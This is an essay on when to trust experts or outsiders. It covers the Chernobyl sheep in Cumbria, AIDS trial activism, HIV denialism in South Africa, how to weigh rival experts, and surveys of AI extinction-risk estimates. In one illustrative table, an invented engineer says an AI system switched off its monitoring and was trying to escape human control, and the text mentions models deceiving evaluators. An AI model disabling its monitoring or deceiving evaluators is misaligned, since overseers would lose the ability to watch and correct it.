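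The farmers did know about sheep. Government scientists fenced sheep into plots spread with different amounts of bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, to test whether it would reduce contamination. The farmers objected that these sheep were used to open hills and would lose condition in a pen, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists went ahead, then quietly abandoned the trials for that reason. Officials also advised farmers to keep their lambs longer on the cleaner valley pastures, although the valleys had so little grass that, as one farmer said, they would be "reduced to a desert in days". Some farmers who followed advice to wait before selling lost compensation because they missed the deadline for a sale.

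Many farmers also suspected that the caesium had come from Sellafield, the nearby nuclear complex, where a reactor fire in 1957 had spread radioactivity over much the same area. Scientists replied that they could tell the sources apart by the ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134, which rises with age because caesium-134 decays much faster. The ratio was about ten to one in typical Sellafield material and about two to one in fresh fallout from Chernobyl. For at least a year the scientists presented this as clear proof that Sellafield was not to blame. Later, Wynne writes, they admitted that only about half of the caesium had come from Chernobyl, and that the rest had come from sources including weapons tests and the 1957 fire.

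The farmers were therefore right that some of the contamination was old and that some had probably come from nearby. Those who thought that none of it had come from Russia, as they put it, were wrong. Some also believed that the authorities had measured the hills before 1986 and hidden the results. Nisbet writes that nobody had taken such measurements, which was a serious omission.

Wynne plainly sympathizes with the farmers, and interviews can show that people distrust experts but not that they should. *Woolly thinking in the field*, a Times Higher Education review of a later book on local environmental disputes, called the book's similar findings "hardly surprising". The bentonite trial is stronger evidence than the farmers' general suspicions, because they made a prediction that came true.

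Relations improved when the two sides worked together. From August 1986 farmers could move sheep off the restricted land after a test. Sheep above the limit were marked with paint and could not go to slaughter until they passed. Farmers helped the monitoring teams and discussed the readings with them. They could also see how rough the readings were. One farmer watched 13 or 14 sheep fail, but only three failed a second test. The system protected consumers. In 1989 inspectors checked more than 11,000 carcasses from the restricted areas and found none over the limit. Surveys in 2010 and 2011 put the highest likely dose to people who ate the lamb at about a fifth of the usual reference level. The government lifted the last restrictions in June 2012 after consulting farmers, the meat industry and independent scientists.

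### Patients who redesigned drug trials

Unlike the Cumbrian farmers, who knew something useful before the scientists arrived, American AIDS activists had to learn much of what they needed. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) describes how they did it. Mark Harrington of the protest group ACT UP had studied German art and film and was writing film scripts. He stayed up one night listing the words he would have to understand, and the list grew into a fifty-page glossary for other members. Brenda Lein, in San Francisco, read a foot-high stack of papers about one drug some ten times before it began to make sense.

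The AIDS activists made mistakes as they learned the science. The virologist Douglas Richman recalled that Harrington's first lecture to researchers contained errors "I would have punished a medical student for", but later considered him a sophisticated and important contributor. Anthony Fauci, who ran the government institute in charge of the trials, said some activists had no idea what they were talking about and others were brilliant, more so than some of the scientists.

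Their main complaint was about who could join a trial. Researchers wanted patients who were as alike as possible and took no other medicines, so that any difference between the groups would be due to the drug. Terry Sutton, an activist threatened with blindness from an infection, could not join a trial of a drug for it because he had already taken another. The activists argued that such rules were cruel and produced bad data. Desperate patients lied to get into trials or secretly took other medicines once they were in.

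Suppose, for example, that a drug cuts the death rate from 40% to 20%, and that 30 of the 100 patients in the untreated group secretly take it. About 34 of that group will die instead of 40. The drug will then appear to save 14 lives in every hundred instead of 20, and a small trial may miss the benefit altogether.

Specialists had made this criticism before the activists did. In 1983 Alvan Feinstein, an authority on clinical trials at Yale, distinguished "fastidious" trials, which aim for uniform patients and unambiguous results, from "pragmatic" ones, which test a treatment on the varied patients whom doctors actually see. John James, a former computer programmer who edited a newsletter on AIDS treatments, found the distinction in a later book and passed it on to his readers. Activists could then join the specialists' argument and find allies in it. They won broader entry rules, more varied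 groups of patients, and permission for patients to take other medicines during trials. They also gained voting seats on the NIH committees that oversaw AIDS drug research.

AIDS activists needed more than knowledge of the science to get a say in research. They also protested, with more than 1,000 people demonstrating at the Food and Drug Administration in 1988 and again at the NIH in 1990. Researchers also needed patients to enrol in trials and follow the rules, and the activists could claim to speak for those patients. That claim was questionable because the leaders were mostly white, middle-class, well-educated men. One activist later said, "I never represented people with AIDS. I represented activists."

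Researchers had good reasons for wanting controls. As hopes of a quick cure faded and doctors disputed how much the existing drugs helped, several leading activists also began to ask for stricter trials and harder data. Others accused them of losing touch with patients. Epstein (1996) fairly concludes in *Impure Science* that "no party has had all the answers". The entry rules were too strict, as the activists argued, but the researchers were right that patients would not learn which drugs worked without controlled trials.

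### Scientists who denied that HIV causes AIDS

Peter Duesberg had better credentials than any of these activists. He was a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, a member of the National Academy of Sciences, and an expert on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. From 1987 he argued that HIV was harmless and that AIDS had other causes, chiefly recreational drugs and, later, the AIDS drug AZT. Kary Mullis, who won a Nobel Prize for inventing a way to copy DNA, also doubted that HIV caused AIDS.

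The evidence against the dissenters, who denied that HIV causes AIDS, is overwhelming. Karetnikov (2015) sets it out in *Questioning the HIV-AIDS Hypothesis*, a reply to an article that had defended them in a public health journal a year earlier. Laboratory workers accidentally exposed to purified HIV became infected and developed AIDS-like symptoms, and genetic sequencing matched the virus in their blood to the one they had handled. Many children who caught HIV from their mothers developed AIDS and died, and recreational drugs could not explain their deaths. Drug combinations that target HIV sharply reduced deaths. Karetnikov adds that none of the leading dissenters had ever worked on HIV or AIDS.

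For years the theory had little effect on what doctors did. Then it reached Thabo Mbeki, who became president of South Africa in 1999. According to *A socio-political history of South Africa's National Health Insurance*, he came across it in a newspaper article by a magistrate with no medical training, who had drawn on the American dissenters. Mbeki questioned whether HIV caused AIDS and put Duesberg on an advisory panel. *"Make America Healthy Again" will make the world sicker* recounts that more than 5,000 scientists and clinicians signed a declaration that HIV was the cause. His government still restricted the use of nevirapine, which protects babies from infection and which it could have had for free. It also obstructed international grants for treatment, and the health minister promoted lemon juice, beetroot and garlic.

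Chigwedere, Seage and colleagues (2008), in *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa*, estimated how many lives were lost because patients did not get treatment they could have had. For each year from 2000 to 2005, they multiplied the number of AIDS deaths by the gap between the share of patients who could have been treated and the share who were. In 2005, for example, 320,000 people died. Chigwedere and colleagues judged that treatment could have reached 50% of those who needed it, but it reached 23%, so they counted 27% of the deaths, or 86,400, as lost lives. Their total for the six years was more than 330,000. By a similar method, they estimated that 35,000 babies were born with HIV because their mothers did not get nevirapine.

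These figures depend on what share of patients South Africa could have treated by 2005. The total falls to 226,800 if it could have reached only 40%, and rises to 503,300 if it could have reached 70%. The main assumption of 50% looks cautious, since neighbouring Botswana reached 85% and Namibia 71%. AIDSTruth's *New study confirms that AIDS denialism caused more than 330 000 deaths* cites a separate estimate by the economist Nicoli Nattrass of 343,000 preventable deaths between 1999 and 2007. She based it on treatment rates in the Western Cape, a province that defied the national policy.

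Both estimates measure the effect of the government's policy. They don't show how many people would have died if Duesberg had kept quiet, because Mbeki might have found other reasons to resist the drugs. But a few well-known scientists made it easier for him to present a settled question as an open one. People without scientific credentials helped defeat the policy. The Treatment Action Campaign, a patients' movement, took the health minister to court and in 2002 won an order that public hospitals provide nevirapine.

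The tobacco industry had already shown how useful a distinguished name can be. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe how cigarette companies recruited scientists to keep the dangers of smoking in dispute. One of them was Frederick Seitz, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences. From 1979 he helped the company R.J. Reynolds distribute $45 million for medical research, although he had earned his reputation in solid-state physics.

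### What the useful outsiders had in common

In each dispute, the people in charge and their challengers were right about different things.

| Dispute | Where the people in charge were right | Where their challengers were right |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | Tracing chains of failures was the best method available | The summary hid the uncertainty, and the study's staff had evaded good criticism |
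| Gene splicing | Most of the research could go ahead with precautions | Technicians needed training and a voice in oversight |
| Sheep in Cumbria | Chernobyl had contaminated the hills, and testing sheep protected consumers | Fencing ruined the experiment, valley grass was too scarce, and some of the caesium was older |
| American AIDS trials | Controlled trials were needed to find out which drugs worked | Strict entry rules shut out patients and spoiled some of the data |
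| HIV in South Africa | AIDS drugs have side effects | HIV causes AIDS, and the drugs do far more good than harm |

The challengers in South Africa included almost all of the world's AIDS researchers, so not every dispute in the table was between experts and the public. Credentials also don't predict who was right. Duesberg and Lewis had them, while Harrington and the farmers did not.

The outsiders who helped most made claims that someone could check. The farmers predicted what would happen to fenced sheep, and the activists said that patients were breaking the rules of trials. Their vaguer claims, such as the farmers' belief in a cover-up, have held up less well. But Duesberg also made claims that someone could check. If drugs rather than HIV caused AIDS, infected people who took no drugs should have stayed healthy, and they did not. Unlike the farmers and activists, he kept to his theory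 after it had failed.

Useful outsiders also tended to have seen something relevant that the experts had not. Farmers had watched sheep on those hills for decades, and patients knew what other patients told their doctors and what they withheld. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans count such experience as a kind of expertise, though one limited to what the person has experienced. The farmers' knowledge of grazing did not help them tell one source of caesium from another. Duesberg's knowledge of other retroviruses was closer to the subject, and may have misled him because that closeness gave him confidence about a virus he had not studied.

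The activists and the Cambridge board were willing to learn the field and change their minds. If Harrington had kept giving his early lecture, that would have been a good reason to ignore him. The same test applies to insiders. Government scientists in Cumbria could have asked how hill farming worked before designing an experiment on it, and Rasmussen's staff could have answered their reviewers.

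The harm that would follow if an outsider were wrong also matters. If the Cambridge board had been wrong about the need for extra safeguards, some laboratories would have wasted time and money. When Mbeki acted on Duesberg's theory, people who could have lived for years died. A government can reasonably test a doubtful claim, or take a cheap precaution because of it, on much weaker evidence than it would need to give up a treatment that works.

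### Why famous cases mislead

Cumbria, the AIDS trials and South Africa are a few cases that became famous because something surprising happened in them, so they are weak evidence for a general rule about deferring to local people. This limits both the conclusion from Cumbria and the AIDS trials that experts should usually defer and the conclusion from South Africa that they never should.

Histories can make outsiders look more reliable than they are, because correct warnings make good stories. Suppose outsiders make 1,000 warnings that contradict the experts, and 50 are right. If historians write about 40 of the correct warnings and only 19 of the 950 mistaken ones, then 40 of the 59 famous warnings were correct, and a reader would think outsiders are right about two-thirds of the time, when the true figure is 5%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Histories can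 also understate how often outsiders are right, because some correct warnings left no trace when nobody with power looked into them.

Wynne and Epstein chose their cases partly because laypeople had something to contribute. Epstein writes that AIDS research is not typical of science. The activists came from communities that already had organisations, money, political experience and many educated members, including doctors and scientists. Young people with the disease often had years of apparent health when they could campaign, and the activists worked on clinical trials, which cannot run without patients. Breast cancer campaigners later copied some of their methods, and one went to the staff of James's newsletter to learn how drug regulation worked. But Epstein writes that by 1995 no other patients' group had come close to challenging research methods so deeply.

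## When is it reasonable to judge a warning by who gives it?

People who most need an expert's advice are usually the least able to check it. A member of parliament might call a witness because she cannot find out for herself whether AI systems hide dangerous abilities. Socrates raises the same problem in Plato's *Charmides* when he wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one.

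Someone who hears two experts contradict each other can try to settle the issue herself or to work out which expert is more reliable. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* points out that settling it herself is unpromising, because the experts' training gives them a large advantage over her. So she can often reasonably judge a warning partly by who gives it, if she relies on facts about the speaker that bear on whether the warning is true.

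### Five kinds of evidence about rival experts

The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, listed five kinds of evidence a layperson might have: the experts' arguments, their credentials, their interests and biases, their past record, and the number of other experts who agree with each.

An expert's arguments are hard for a listener to use because only another expert can check most of the steps. A listener can still notice when one expert answers every objection and the other never does, which Goldman takes as some sign of superior knowledge. But a well-coached witness can also sound quick and sure. Some experts give listeners no argument to judge. Boyd (2023), in *Black-Box Expertise and AI Discourse*, complains that the consulting firm McKinsey supported its estimate that generative AI could add up to $4.4 trillion to the world economy by citing a "proprietary database" and more than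 100 unnamed experts.

Agreement among experts is weak evidence if they all copied the same person. Credentials have a similar weakness, because the people who award a degree mostly certify that the student has learned what they believe. If a field is mistaken, its graduates may repeat the mistake. A layperson can more easily find out whether an expert has a stake in the dispute, but experts on both sides often do. Researchers throughout a field may also exaggerate their findings to attract money, and then asking a second one won't expose the bias.

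Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence of whether to trust them. In 2000, only someone with special knowledge could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there can check by looking up. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right must know something, even if nobody else can follow the calculations. People with proven records can then vouch for their students and colleagues. But laypeople seldom have the record when they need it. A juror, for example, can't leave the courtroom to find out how often each expert witness has been right.

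### Does authority depend on being trusted?

These tests gave parents little help in one case in 2021. That September, the committee that advises the British government on vaccines declined to recommend COVID-19 vaccination for all healthy 12-to-15-year-olds because it thought the medical benefit was too small, given the uncertainty about a heart inflammation linked to some of the vaccines. The American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended vaccination. The British government also went ahead with vaccination a few days after its committee's decision, partly to avoid more disruption to schools.

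In *Expertise, disagreement, and trust in vaccine science and policy*, Giubilini, Gur-Arie and Jamrozik (2023) argue that none of Goldman's five criteria would have helped a parent much. The experts on each side might have similar credentials and records, and most parents can't assess the statistics. They define expert authority as the extent to which people trust experts to provide reliable information in their field, so experts on matters of public interest cannot have authority without public trust. They argue that experts should earn this trust by admitting uncertainty and disagreement, and by saying which values lie behind their advice.

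The journal Diametros printed the article in 2025 with two replies. In *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, Watson (2025) answers that authority depends on what a person is in a position to know. The prophet Cassandra was right even though nobody believed her. And if public trust conferred authority, creationists and Darwinists who were trusted equally would both have it while contradicting each other. Watson also doubts that openness reliably produces trust. When the private emails of climate scientists at the University of East Anglia became public, many readers mistook normal scientific behaviour for misconduct. Charlatans can also fake humility. Watson thinks laypeople should suspend judgement while the experts in a field are split, and seek help from experts they already trust in neighbouring fields. The other reply, Popa's (2025) *Handling Disagreement in Vaccine Research*, focuses on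 trustworthy institutions rather than trustworthy experts.

Separating expertise from standing resolves much of the disagreement. Watson is right that trust can't make anyone an expert, and Giubilini and colleagues are right that an expert whom nobody trusts can't do the public much good. But a parent who suspends judgement, as Watson advises, still has to weigh the possible harms, because leaving a child unvaccinated is also a choice. The parent may also know things that neither committee does, such as how badly the child coped when school closed.

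### Doing the work and understanding it

Experts from neighbouring fields can help because people can understand work that they cannot do. In *Expertise Revisited I*, the sociologists Collins and Evans (2015) distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss that work competently. People acquire interactional expertise by spending a long time in conversation with those who do the work.

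The idea goes back to debates about artificial intelligence and the sociology of knowledge, but Collins coined the term to describe his own experience. From the mid-1990s he spent years among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, and he began to join in their technical arguments. In a heated argument in 2000, he told Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO project, that the team did not yet understand the noise in its 40-metre prototype well enough to build machines four kilometres long. Collins understood this objection well enough to argue it with the director, but he had relied on Bob Spero, a disaffected LIGO physicist, to supply it.

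Collins and Evans think interactional expertise can be as good as a practitioner's expertise for making technical judgements. They call the strongest version of this claim a bold conjecture that may be wrong. They looked for its limits by testing blind people, who have learned to talk about sight without seeing, and were surprised not to find the limit there. They also warn against letting people into technical debates just because they say they have interactional expertise, which someone has to establish independently.

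By these definitions, the Cumbrian farmers had contributory expertise in keeping hill sheep, and Mark Harrington, the AIDS activist who started with a glossary, acquired interactional expertise in drug trials. The lawyer before the parliamentary committee could acquire interactional expertise too if she spent a few years talking with people who test AI systems, but a weekend of reading their reports would not be enough. The remark that she is not an AI researcher means only that she doesn't do the work. Critics think Collins and Evans leave the public too small a part in technical decisions, but their scheme doesn't require experts to have a degree.

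### When experience improves judgement

People can also do a job for decades without getting better at the judgments it requires. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, the psychologists Kahneman and Klein (2009) started from opposing views of expert intuition. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman had felt sure he could tell which candidates would make good officers, even after the statistics showed that his assessments were nearly worthless. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions without comparing options. Though they had expected to disagree, both concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust only when the environment is regular enough to offer reliable cues and the expert has had long practice with quick, clear feedback.

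Nurses in newborn intensive care can meet both conditions. Some could detect dangerous infections before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. But even quick, clear feedback can teach the wrong lesson. An early twentieth-century doctor seemed to be good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid, but he was infecting them himself, because he checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues and didn't wash his hands between patients.

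In other settings there is little to learn. The political scientist Philip Tetlock found that highly educated specialists' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that such forecasting is impossible. They also think most expertise is "fractionated", meaning that a professional is skilled at some parts of her job and not at others. An auditor may be good at checking what customers owe a company but much worse at spotting fraud. She may feel equally sure of both judgements, so her confidence is a poor guide to which one to trust.

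Estimating AI risk often requires several of these partial skills at once. A biologist may know what it takes to make a pathogen, while an AI researcher knows what a model can do. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that workshop participants thought that meaningful estimates need people who know both subjects and that such people are rare.

Forecasts that AI will cause human extinction meet neither of Kahneman and Klein's conditions. Nobody has had practice at predicting human extinction, because it has never happened, and nobody would be left to learn from the result. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe the subject as having slow feedback and "elusive proxies" for long-run outcomes. Forecasters often estimate the chance of an event from how often similar events have occurred, but *AI existential risk probabilities are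 too unreliable to inform policy* objects that there is never one clearly correct set of events to compare.

Forecasts of what AI will be able to do next year are much easier to learn from. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 specialists and "superforecasters" (people with proven records of predicting events). By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the near-term questions were known. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well overall. But participants underestimated AI progress, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters underestimated it most.

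*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found much the same over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public expected too little progress, AI experts came closer but still expected too little, and company leaders expected only slightly too much. So people inside the field have earned some credibility when they predict what AI will be able to do.

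That credit may not carry over to predictions of harm. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that people who forecast well on short, precise questions may do badly on long-term, vague ones. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, writes that forecasters with good records on AI capabilities have done worse on politics and culture, which also affect how much harm a capable system does. AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that researchers still have to find out how their accuracy declines on less ordinary ones.

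In the 2022 tournament, specialists put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, while superforecasters put it at 1%. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, said in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains." Neither number deserves to be believed just because of who gave it, and nor does a sceptic's confident zero. But Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, so a forecaster who sets out an explicit argument can still ask people to judge the argument.

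### How much should a motive count?

Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs. Only 5% of the reports sponsored by drug companies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 38% of those sponsored by non-profits. Companies could have paid for studies of their more promising drugs, which would explain some of the gap. Even so, a reader should give less weight to praise for a drug, and more to criticism of it, when its maker paid for the study.

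How much a warning should raise a listener's estimate of danger depends on how often the speaker would give it if there were no danger. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a new AI system is dangerous, and an engineer warns that it is. She would do so 80% of the time if the system were dangerous and 20% of the time if it were safe. Out of 1,000 such systems, 100 would be dangerous, and she would warn about 80 of them. The other 900 would be safe, and she would warn about 180 of those. So 80 of her 260 warnings would be correct, and hearing one should raise the listener's estimate from 10% to about 31%.

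Now suppose the engineer sells safety tests and would warn 60% of the time even if there were no danger. She would warn about 80 of the dangerous systems, but also about 540 of the safe ones. Of her 620 warnings, 80 would be correct, so hearing one should raise the estimated chance of danger to only about 13%.

In general, a warning multiplies the odds that the danger is real by the chance that the person would give it if the danger were real, divided by the chance that they would give it if there were no danger. The odds here start at 1 to 9. The first engineer's warning multiplies them by 4, and the warning from the engineer who sells tests multiplies them by only 1⅓.

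| Speaker (invented numbers) | Warns if danger is real | Warns if it is not | Probability of danger after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special motive | 80% | 20% | 31% |
| Gains by warning | 80% | 60% | 13% |
| Equally likely to warn either way | 80% | 80% | 10% |
| Loses by warning | 40% | 2% | 69% |

A motive to warn can make a warning useless as evidence, but it doesn't make the danger less likely than it was before anyone spoke. In the third row, the listener's estimate stays at 10%. The person in the last row would lose her job by speaking. She often keeps quiet about real dangers but rarely raises a false alarm, so her warning is much stronger evidence than the others.

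People who accuse a speaker of having a motive usually stop once they have proved that it exists. To discount the warning, they would also need to show how often the speaker raises false alarms, which past warnings might reveal. Some speakers have motives both to give a warning and to stay quiet. When the head of an AI company calls AI dangerous, the warning may attract investors who want something powerful, or it may frighten customers away, and a critic has to say which effect is larger.

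### Ten witnesses from one community

Suppose ten engineers, each as reliable as the one with no special motive, all warn about the same system. If they reached their conclusions independently, two warnings would raise the probability of danger from 10% to 64%, three would raise it to 88%, and ten would make it almost certain. If nine of them are only repeating the first, all ten warnings raise it only to 31%.

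Goldman makes the point with a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. They would agree with him whether he was right or wrong, so their agreement is no further evidence that he is right. The same is true of a follower who agrees only 40% of the time, if the rate is the same whether the guru is right or wrong. A second opinion adds support only if the second person is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. This could be because she ran her own experiment, or because she studied the first person's reasons closely enough to catch a mistake. Suppose that, after hearing the first engineer's warning, a second engineer would agree 90% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it were not. The two warnings together would then raise the probability of danger to 40%.

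Most members of a professional community fall somewhere between followers and independent witnesses. They read the same papers and often depend on the same employers or funders. Many also joined because they already shared the community's outlook. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 specialists in AI risk, acknowledges that experts who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than experts in general. A company's engineers may be less worried, since people who think its product could kill everyone have a reason not to work there. Ten signatures from one AI safety group or one AI company are usually stronger evidence than one opinion, but much weaker than ten independent opinions.

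To judge how much more a warning from ten experts should count than a warning from one, a reader can ask which of the ten did separate work. The case that HIV causes AIDS rested on separate evidence from laboratory accidents, infected babies and the success of the new drugs, not on how many scientists signed a declaration. Any of these three lines of evidence could have turned out differently.

### What the speaker saw, inferred, forecasts and values

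A listener can accept some parts of a statement and reject others. She can separate what the speaker saw, what he inferred from it, what he forecasts and what he values, then ask whether he is qualified to speak on each. The table shows this for an invented engineer who has just left an AI company.

| Part | What the engineer says | What would qualify him | How others could check |
|---|---|---|---|
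| Saw | The system switched off its monitoring in three tests | Being present, or reading the records | Look at the records and ask others who were there |
| Inferred | It was trying to escape human control | Skill at finding out why AI systems act as they do | Run new tests that could support another explanation |
| Forecasts | Systems like it will cause a catastrophe within ten years | A good record on similar forecasts, which nobody has | Examine his reasons, and ask what should happen sooner if he is right |
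| Values | The company should stop, whatever the cost | No technical qualification | Ask who would bear the risk and who would bear the cost |

The engineer may describe the tests accurately and still be wrong about why the system behaved as it did. The system may have switched off its monitoring because it misread a routine instruction, and a colleague who studies such errors might be better able to tell. The engineer's years at the company don't give him special skill at forecasting a catastrophe or entitle him to decide for everyone else how much risk is worth taking.

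People other than the expert may be better able to judge the values involved in a decision. In Watson's example, a surgeon recommends an operation for chronic pain, but having it would keep the patient from travelling to see her grandchildren for six months. The surgeon knows how likely the operation is to work, but the patient knows better whether the relief is worth that wait.

Reassuring statements need the same treatment. A company executive who says a system is "safe enough to release" may have seen good test results. He has also inferred that the tests would have caught a serious problem, and he is forecasting that customers won't use the system in untested ways. The word "enough" is a value judgement about how much risk other people should accept.

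Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic set off a national argument in September 2026. People who leave AI companies, as he did, may have seen things that outsiders have not. Listeners who trust them for that reason can easily make the mistake of trusting their forecasts and politics too. Critics who find the invented engineer's forecast absurd can make the opposite mistake. They may stop listening and never ask for the records of the three tests.

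## Who is an expert on the risks of advanced AI, and how much depends on the answer?

A listener who wants a second opinion on the invented engineer's forecast of catastrophe must decide whom to ask. At least five groups have some claim to be qualified: people who build AI models, safety researchers, forecasters with good track records, social scientists, and specialists in security and weapons.

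### Five candidates

AI developers know best what current models can do and how training changes them, but making a system work is a different job from ruling out a disaster. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, points out that most AI research rewards good average performance, while safety research has to show that certain failures never happen. Most developers would be pleased with a score of 99.9%, but a safety researcher needs to know what went wrong in the other 0.1% of cases. Developers also have money and careers at stake. They disagree with each other about the risk, too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which argues for a halt, reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance of a civilisation-scale disaster at 10–25%. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has put the chance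 of an AI catastrophe below 1%.

Safety researchers have thought longest about how a capable system might escape control, and some of them test whether models deceive their evaluators. But most of them chose the field because they were already worried about the danger, and they may not check each other's work enough. Navaie examined ten papers on alignment, the problem of making an AI system's aims fit human values. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations seriously. The sample was small, and Navaie coded the papers alone.

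Forecasters are used to putting numbers on uncertain events, and few have a career in AI to protect. But their track records come from short-term questions, and many of them have misjudged AI progress.

Social scientists study much of what determines whether a dangerous AI system causes damage, such as how companies compete and how governments respond to early accidents. But they usually have to rely on others for their technical assumptions. An economist who assumes that AI will remain an assistant to human workers will forecast little danger from it, and can't tell from economics whether that assumption is wrong.

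Specialists in security and weapons know how attackers behave and how hard it is to turn instructions into a working weapon. Their experience is mostly with human opponents, so it may help less with a system that acts against everyone's wishes. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 100 national security practitioners. In the foreword, a retired general and the head of the institute that ran the survey write that experts still disagree on "whether a loss of control would even be visible before it mattered".

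### Does AI risk have experts at all?

One can also argue that none of these people is an expert on the main question, because nobody has had practice at predicting AI catastrophes. Navaie's comparison with aviation supports this view. Aircraft designers aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and they have long records of what fails and how often. AI safety researchers have no such records and no agreed list of the ways AI systems can fail, and the systems keep changing. Navaie therefore thinks such a numerical target makes no sense for AI yet.

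*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports an early survey of AI researchers, gave reasons to be more hopeful about forecasting AI progress. Progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy had been regular over long periods, as had AI's progress in games and computer vision. AI researchers could use such trends to make forecasts, and averaging many forecasts would cancel out some individual errors.

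The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament partly supports this argument. Its specialists and superforecasters did far better on short-term questions than educated members of the public, whose typical score would have put them at about the third percentile of participants. The participants' median forecast was also clearly more accurate than a typical individual's. But individuals did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other assuming that the current trend would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen.

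So there are experts on parts of AI risk, but nobody has shown skill at combining the parts into a probability of extinction.

### What each group estimates

The best-known figures come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. Of these, 1,321 estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median estimate was 5%, and the mean was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very high numbers. According to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), between 37.8% and 51.4% of the researchers saw at least a 10% chance of consequences as serious as extinction.

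*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of about 50% to nearly the same question among people who came to a Harvard event on the subject, before they had heard the speakers. The slightly different wording may have contributed, but the median is probably high mainly because worried people are more likely to attend. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers. Their median answer was 10%, and nine-tenths of the answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Because the models learned from much of the same human writing, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 241 independent opinions would be.

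In the 2022 tournament, AI specialists and superforecasters answered the same questions. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* reports that the median probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 3% among the specialists and 0.38% among the superforecasters. For a catastrophe, defined as AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% and 2.1%.

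Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed a standing panel. Its *Wave 2* (2025) drew on 63 computer scientists, 57 industry professionals, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks, as well as superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences between the professions in the panel's first three months. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that in May and June 2026 the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 10% if it is rapid.

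Safety leaders gave much higher numbers. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports on 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk in 2026. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The question didn't mention AI, and one respondent was thinking mostly of nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Others counted a future as disempowerment only if it preserved few or no human values.

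| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, no date given | 5% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 2.1% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | AI kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 12% |
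| Expert panel, 2026 | The same, if AI progress is slow | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | The same, if AI progress is rapid | 10% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, any cause | 25% |

A recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions on AI governance and risk. Of those who gave a region, 79% came from North America or Europe and fewer than 1% from Africa. Of those who named an employer, 45% worked at universities and 4%, or nine people, at leading AI companies.

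The experts in the Delphi study saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years from each of 18 kinds of AI risk if nobody added new safeguards. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, they put the chance at 21.5%, or 12% with practical safeguards. In the 2022 tournament, the groups' estimates of AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. Most of that gap probably comes from different definitions of catastrophe. The Delphi study set the threshold at a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, whereas the tournament required about 800 million deaths.

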